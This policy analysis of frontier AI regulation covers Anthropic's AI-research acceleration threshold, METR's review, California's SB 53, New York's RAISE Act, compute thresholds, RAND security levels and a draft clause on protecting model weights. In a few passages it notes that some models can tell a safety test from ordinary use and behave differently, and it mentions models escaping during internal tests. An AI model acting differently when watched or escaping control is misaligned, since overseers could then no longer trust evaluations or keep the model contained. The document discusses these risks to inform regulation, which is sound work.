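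The threshold measures the pace of progress, not how much faster each researcher works. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, explains why the two differ so much. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast, the square of the algorithmic speed-up. A threshold of doubled researcher productivity would therefore have been reached much earlier.

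Anthropic changed the definition twice within five months of the February rewrite. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only keeping progress at its old rate while other sources of progress slowed. It argued that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway growth, but AI could then be doing most of the research without triggering the threshold.

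In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a best estimate slightly under 2 but acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

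METR spent August to October studying benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewing researchers, although it did not try those models itself. Its main analysis used a composite of many benchmarks and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures from Brinsa's account show how uncertain that is:

| Estimate | Rate compared with earlier progress |
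|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Interval allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October 2026, also a subjective estimate. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. A regulator could not tell from these numbers whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", helps because it lets the company act on a forecast without waiting for a measurement that may never be precise enough.

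Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers accelerate. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

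On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, in its documentation for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research programme.

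### What meeting the threshold required

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. For this threshold, the company's plan consists of:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies
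- its own attacks on its safeguards, which should find more weaknesses than its bug bounty does
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

Anthropic (2026) reports that the company had launched the security projects by April 2026 and that in October it met its goal for attacking its own biological and chemical safeguards. The stricter measures appear only among its recommendations to the industry. One is security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND that should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Another is controls that even the chief executive couldn't get around.

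The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was firmer. It allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. At the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, these included protection against theft by states. In the later edition, Anthropic recommends strong security to everyone, including itself, but no longer makes it a condition of going ahead.

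Even the requirement for outside review is uncertain. Anthropic must arrange a full review whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic reached its November decision by looking at future models, so it isn't clear that any existing model qualifies. The company could remove the doubt by treating the whole programme's crossing of the threshold as enough to trigger the review.

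The review has been useful when it has happened. METR (2026) examined the same part of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company was expected to revise the public report afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report but had not.

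### What California and New York enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

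The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, including:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
- applying safeguards and reviewing them before release or extensive internal use
- using outside assessors
- securing unreleased models against theft
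- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. After making a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification for the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

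These duties ensure that the developer addresses each subject, but not that it does so well. A developer that incorporates very few standards can comply by accurately describing that approach. The duty to justify changes has the same weakness as comply-or-explain rules, because a change can take effect even if nobody finds the justification convincing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a duty to publish and follow a framework. It is still stricter in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days (or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury). Repeat violations can cost a developer $3 million, and a new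 office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and read their frameworks.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This goal-based minimum applied regardless of what the developer had promised, but the amendments removed it.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either Act. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling could displace either Act.

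### Whether enforceable promises become modest ones

A developer that can be punished for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Suppose it thinks it has a 70% chance of installing a difficult safeguard by June. Publishing a commitment to that deadline would carry a 30% chance of a violation, and the developer could avoid nearly all of that risk by writing only that it will "work towards" the safeguard.

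The fine alone gives companies little reason for such caution. At the Californian maximum, the expected penalty for one violation would be $300,000, or 0.06% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. Embarrassment and lawsuits from investors or customers could do far more damage. A vague promise also has a disadvantage if customers and employees value firm ones, so the law's effect could go either way.

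Companies appear to separate what the law can enforce from what they hope to do. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a developer weakens only its voluntary document, the state may have no commitment to enforce.

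Anthropic's rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this is only weak evidence that enforcement leads companies to promise less, because Anthropic cited competitors' behaviour as its reason and OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals months before the law existed. Keeping separate documents can also be innocent, since it lets a company try an ambitious goal without risking a penalty for missing it. The law has at least made companies cover subjects in the enforceable document that they might otherwise leave out.

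### When the computing threshold goes stale

All of this applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations, and a leading developer can now build a frontier model with fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

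SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Another round of 2 × 10²⁵ raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the model a frontier model under the Act. If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch with a more efficient design, the count restarts at zero, even though the new model may be more capable.

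If Kaplan counted training as the Act does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the Act's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or started training, one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish a framework and to publish a transparency report with each release cover only its frontier models. A model below the threshold could therefore be the most capable on the market without either duty applying to it. Anthropic may well publish the same information voluntarily, but the law was meant to end reliance on voluntary publication.

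The gap grows as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Shortly after that, it would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Distillation also widens the gap, because the Act doesn't clearly count the computing that went into the original model. New York's bill of June 2025 partly addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

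Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether the law's definitions still reflect technological developments, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, how easily outsiders could verify a new threshold, and whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them.

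The last consideration is a reason to keep a computing threshold, because a developer can estimate a model's training operations in advance but can't fully test the model until it exists. One option would be to use the computing threshold as an early trigger and add a capability test before release or extensive internal use, so that the rules would still cover a capable model trained with too little computing to reach the threshold.

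However, the department can only recommend changes. The European Commission can change the threshold itself, but California needs a new statute. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the department identified the problem.

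## Choosing a combination for frontier AI and checking that it still rises

A year's delay in updating a threshold might be tolerable for motorcycle helmets, but frontier AI has six features that make it harder to regulate:

- Models improve fast. METR's measure of task length doubles every four to seven months.
- Few firms build them. The drafters of the EU's Code expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15.
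- Much of the risky work happens inside companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that developers often use their most capable models internally before release, when few rules apply.
- Measurement is immature. Some models can tell a safety test from ordinary use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.
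- Regulators are short of experts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- The harm could be too large to learn from. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that by the time the evidence is complete, it may be too late to act. They compare this to closing borders after a disease has already spread.

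Fast change favours open wording, because a fixed text soon goes out of date. A shortage of experts favours fixed wording, because almost anyone can check it. No single mechanism meets both needs, so a drafter has to use each one where it works best:

| Mechanism | In its favour | Against it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | A small staff can check it | A named test can be out of date within months | Deadlines, records, basic security |
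| Goal-based rule | Survives a change of method | Hard to judge before an accident | Protection against named attackers |
| Management-based rule | Covers work that outsiders can't see | Can decay into paperwork | Responsibilities, logs, internal use |
| State-of-the-art duty | Rises as research improves | A few developers may end up defining it | Tests of models and safeguards |
| Scheduled increases | Give firms time to build | Nobody can forecast capabilities years ahead | Facilities with long lead times |
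| Compulsory review | Updates lists and numbers | Too slow if it takes years | Every fixed requirement, every few months |
| Target set by the best firm | Proves what is possible | Each of a handful of firms can move it | Evidence for a review, not a formula |
| Voluntary label | Rewards leaders | Customers can't see catastrophic risks | Government purchasing |
| Tier triggered by capability | A new model brings new duties without a new rule | Developers gain by reporting a low capability | Security, release, internal use |
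| Comply or explain | Leaves room for better methods | The public can't check secret work | Alternatives that an expert assessor tests |
| Immunity for compliance | Encourages firms to join | Removes the reason to do more | None at present |
| Small fixed reward | Doesn't make accidents cheaper | May not persuade a reluctant firm | Any of the above |

### What to fix and what to leave open

Incident reporting is the most settled practice. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, and three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks before release. According to the law firm BCLP, developers that sign the EU's Code must already report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity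 breach within five. Such deadlines go out of date slowly, so a fixed minimum works well. The drafter should define an incident by what the model did, such as entering a system without permission, so that an escape during an internal test also counts.

Basic protection of a model's weights is nearly as settled. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held in 2023, already thought security against theft was closer to ready for regulation than testing or risk management. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. A drafter can therefore specify the measures that stop ordinary criminals, but has to set a goal for protection against attacks by states.

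For dangerous-capability testing, a rule can set when developers must test, how much time outside testers get and which records to keep, but it shouldn't prescribe the test itself. Toner and Fist considered that premature and suggested that developers first report the tests they run, so that regulators can make the good ones compulsory later. Since then, choosing which tests to require has become harder because some models can detect when they are being tested.

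Effort is easier to count. Mehta weights each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access to the model. In one example, 1,680 hours count as only 588, mainly because the developer's own staff, whose independence weight is 0.3, did 1,200 of them. The weights are placeholders, and some hours may be wasted, but a minimum number of independent hours could be a useful addition to an open-ended duty to use state-of-the-art tests.

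Safeguard testing needs a similar mixture. A rule can require developers to retest a safeguard whenever someone gets around it, but let them choose the method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes current practice, relevant standards and unsolved problems for each part of risk management, so reviewers could use it to judge when a method is ready to become compulsory.

Risk estimation is the least settled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared these frameworks with practice in high-risk industries and gave them low scores. A legal limit on the probability of a catastrophe would therefore rest mostly on guesses. For now, the rule should require each developer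 to publish a risk estimate, its range, the method used and the evidence that would change the estimate.

Internal use needs early attention because so few rules cover it. A fixed rule can require a developer to notify the regulator before giving a more capable model access to the developer's own systems, to keep logs, and to name the people responsible. The EU GPAI Code of Practice already requires developers to divide up responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how guidance can make this kind of duty enforceable, by turning it into a detailed checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries. A fixed rule suits the duty to name a manager for each risk because compliance is easy to check, but the required level of monitoring should stay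 open and rise with the model's capability.

Reporting duties and safeguards also need different definitions of frontier AI. A regulator that wants to know what is coming mainly needs information on the newest models, so the definition for reporting duties should change as models advance. The definition for safeguards should depend on how dangerous a model is, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model comes out.

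### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It defined five security levels by the attackers each level should stop. The last column below, which is not from RAND, gives illustrative triggers for a clause on model weights, partly borrowed from Anthropic's thresholds.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a measure | Trigger |
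|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login | None, since SL2 applies to all |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware keys for sensitive access | Any model the law covers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, the developer's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons |
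| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | AI doubles the developer's pace of progress |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage completely cut off from outside networks | AI can replace the developer's researchers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

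Experts disagreed, for example, about limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A link that carries 10 gigabytes a day can send out more than a billion words of answers daily, but it would take 200 days to leak a 2-terabyte model. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A drafter can respect that by setting the goal of withstanding the attackers RAND identifies and requiring only the specific measures that hardly anyone disputes.

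### A clause for protecting model weights

The clause could read as follows:

1. From the start of training, a developer must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt each copy in storage and in transit, use a login that a fake website cannot capture, log all access, and have independent testers attack these protections every year.
2. The developer must also keep the weights secure against the attackers listed for the model's level, whatever tools those attackers have at the time. The measures in paragraph 1 may not be enough.
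3. A model belongs to the highest level whose trigger it has reached. If the developer cannot show that a model falls short of a trigger, the model belongs to that level. The regulator may relax protection against theft if anyone can already download a model at least as capable of the same harm.
4. A developer that expects to reach a higher level within 24 months must start preparing for it. It must stop training at the trigger until an independent assessor confirms that the protection works.
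5. An expert panel must propose changes to paragraph 1 and to the triggers every six months, and immediately after a serious theft or a newly published attack. Its proposals take effect after three months unless the regulator rejects them and publishes its reasons. No change may reduce overall protection.
6. A developer may replace a measure in paragraph 1 if an independent assessor finds that the alternative serves the same objective at least as well. In an emergency, the developer may make the change first and submit its evidence within 30 days.
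7. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care but gives no immunity, and courts may require more. A developer that passes its annual test may file one full security report a year instead of two.

Paragraph 4 looks two years ahead because secure buildings and chips take years to develop. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, after which a developer should be able to activate it within six months. It concentrates on work that cannot be done at short notice.

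Developers will often misjudge when they will reach the next level. Over 24 months, task length would grow 11-fold at METR's slower rate and 64-fold at its faster one. Preparing too early wastes some money, but a developer that prepares too late has to stop training. The clause could also halt a developer that automates its research before SL5 exists. That would be a serious loss, but Thiergart and colleagues give the approach of fully automated research at a company as a main reason for SL5, because states would have such strong incentives to steal the company's models.

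The SL5 draft also requires FIPS 140-3 validation for the devices that encrypt links between sites. If a drafter added that requirement to paragraph 1, paragraph 6 would let a developer patch a flawed device immediately and justify the patch afterwards.

The legal reward is deliberately small. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that compliance with a federal regime should create no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability. Paragraph 7 is compatible with that position because a court can give evidence whatever weight it deserves.

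### How the clause answers a new attack and a new model

Suppose a developer at SL4 relies on chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory. On 1 March, researchers show that a small device hidden in a server can read the weights as they pass between chips. (According to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models.) Under a rule like FIPS 140, certified equipment would still comply.

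Under paragraph 2, the developer falls short as soon as the method is public, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe a technician to install the device. It has to act even though it has carried out every measure in paragraph 1. On 2 March it stops anyone from approaching the servers alone and begins searching them for hidden devices. The panel meets under paragraph 5 and proposes on 15 March that all developers at SL4 encrypt the traffic between chips. Unless the regulator rejects the proposal, encryption becomes a fixed requirement on 15 June.

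Suppose the same developer trains a more capable model, and an inconclusive test halfway through training suggests that the model could replace the developer's researchers. Because the developer can't show that the model falls short of the trigger, SL5 applies. Training stops until the developer has SL5 protection or better evidence. This requirement applies without a new law, however much computing power the model used.

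The regulator may relax a developer's duty to protect its model against theft if a rival publishes a model equally capable of the harm in question, but not if the rival's model is weaker. In either case, the developer must still prevent its own model from escaping.

A clause on weights also leaves out the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal those ideas and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A register of copies does little to stop an engineer from describing a training method in conversation, so protecting these ideas requires a management-based duty covering who learns which ones.

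### Whether fixed bright lines would be safer

Some critics would replace the open parts of such a clause with fixed limits. Their best argument is that a regulator can't enforce an open duty against a company that knows far more than the regulator does. Martino Lena's complaint that developers apply their own criteria supports this, and so does the fact that data protection regulators mostly enforced the basics. ARI also says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments.

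This is a good reason to put as much as possible into paragraph 1. A team of 36 can check whether every developer uses hardware keys, but would struggle to judge 15 complete security systems. If the regulator is even weaker, an open duty may be close to voluntary.

But a list of fixed limits covers only the attacks its drafters thought of. In the example, a developer with no duty beyond the list could have left its servers exposed from 1 March until 15 June. Fixed limits work best for the basics and for the most extreme cases, such as the halt in paragraph 4, where one mistake could be irreversible. For the cases in between, the regulator needs more expertise. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. This would help, although officials who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their view of the risks. According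 to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

### Whether thresholds should adjust automatically

A six-month review may still be too slow when progress suddenly speeds up. Mehta proposes tying requirements to a public index, as in banking. International rules adopted after the 2008 crisis let regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast.

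In the AI version, each model's score is its training computation multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. An index tracks how quickly these scores are rising across the leading developers, alongside results from capability tests. Controls tighten when progress surges and relax in calmer periods.

In one worked example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations gets 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the upper end of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the top tier. This is an excellent way to discourage secrecy, and paragraph 3 of the clause adopts it.

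Two other parts of the design would be risky in a safety minimum. First, the design measures autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry. If a rival builds one that is twice as autonomous, the first model's autonomy value falls from 0.85 to 0.425 and its score to 3.2 × 10²⁵, so it drops out of the top tier without having changed. Second, the design relaxes controls when progress slows. If capabilities double in one year and stay level the next, growth falls to zero, but the models are still twice as capable as before the doubling.

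Mehta replies that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government than a permanent ratchet. The adjustment also isn't fully automatic, because the regulator must respond publicly to the index but makes the final decision. A reasonable compromise would be to let the pace of progress determine how often developers test and how often the panel meets, while each model's capability determines its safeguards.

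Banks chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models, so regulators barred them from using a risk figure below 72.5% of the one a standard method produces. The same floor could apply to AI developers if they had to calculate a standard capability score beside their own. A developer that rated its model at 40 where the standard method gave 100 would then have to use 72.5.

### Whether the rules would protect the largest firms

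Expensive requirements can also keep out competitors. If SL4 cost €50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue from a developer earning €10 billion and 50% from one earning €100 million. Large developers also help to write the standards. The SL5 draft acknowledges senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and such a standard would be hard to write without their knowledge.

Triggers based on capability reduce the problem, because a small developer whose models aren't dangerous only has to reach SL2. But a small developer with a dangerous model needs the same protection as a large one. Mehta suggests grants and free compliance tools. For security, letting developers rent space in a shared data centre that already meets SL4 might help more. If ten tenants shared it, each would pay €5 million, which the small developer could perhaps afford.

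Requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft makes little sense if they may publish those weights the next day, so a law with this clause also has to say which models developers may publish. Those limits would hurt open-weight developers most. Legislators should debate them directly instead of setting them through a security clause.

### Signs that the minimum has become a ceiling

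Even a well-drafted clause can turn into a ceiling. Five signs would suggest that it has:

| Sign | Data needed | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cluster at the minimum | Each firm's test scores over several years, not just passes and fails | Independent evaluators, reporting to the regulator |
| Firms give identical explanations | The text of every explanation | The regulator, with researchers comparing the texts |
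| Nobody fails an audit | The number of audits, their findings and who paid for them | A public audit office |
| Compliant firms have serious incidents | Incident reports that record which requirements the firm met | The regulator and national security agencies |
| Review dates are old | The last and next review date of each requirement | Anyone, if the regulator publishes them |

Researchers fitted a curve to the scores of thousands of green buildings, but 5 to 15 AI firms are too few for that, so it is better to follow each firm's score over time. If the leader's score falls soon after a minimum takes effect, the leader is probably treating the minimum as permission to do less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that outsiders can already score published frameworks. However, six companies had not published the frameworks they promised, and a good framework doesn't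 guarantee good practice.

A short run of clean audits means little. If a competent auditor would find a serious failure in one audit out of ten, ten audits in a row would still be clean 35% of the time. Thirty in a row would be clean only about 4% of the time, so a run that long is a reason to check the auditors' independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits for frontier AI, so these figures aren't yet available.

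A single incident at a compliant firm doesn't prove the rule inadequate either, since no safeguard is perfect. It is more useful to ask whether the firm failed to do what the rule required or did everything required and was still exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's Code before their incidents in the summer of 2026, and the Commission is still questioning them, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In November the AI Office presented an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum, so it already gathers some of the necessary data. It can get more through formal requests like those Mätzler describes.

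Somebody also has to act on the signs. Kolt and colleagues observe that prominent AI rules provide for their own revision but don't specify what information should lead to it. A drafter can fix this by adding triggers to paragraph 5 that require the panel to meet if 30 audits in a row find no serious failure, if the leading developer's score falls by a tenth, or if a firm that meets every fixed requirement still loses its model weights. A body other than the regulator should check whether these triggers have been met, because a regulator has little reason to publicise evidence that its own standard has stopped working.
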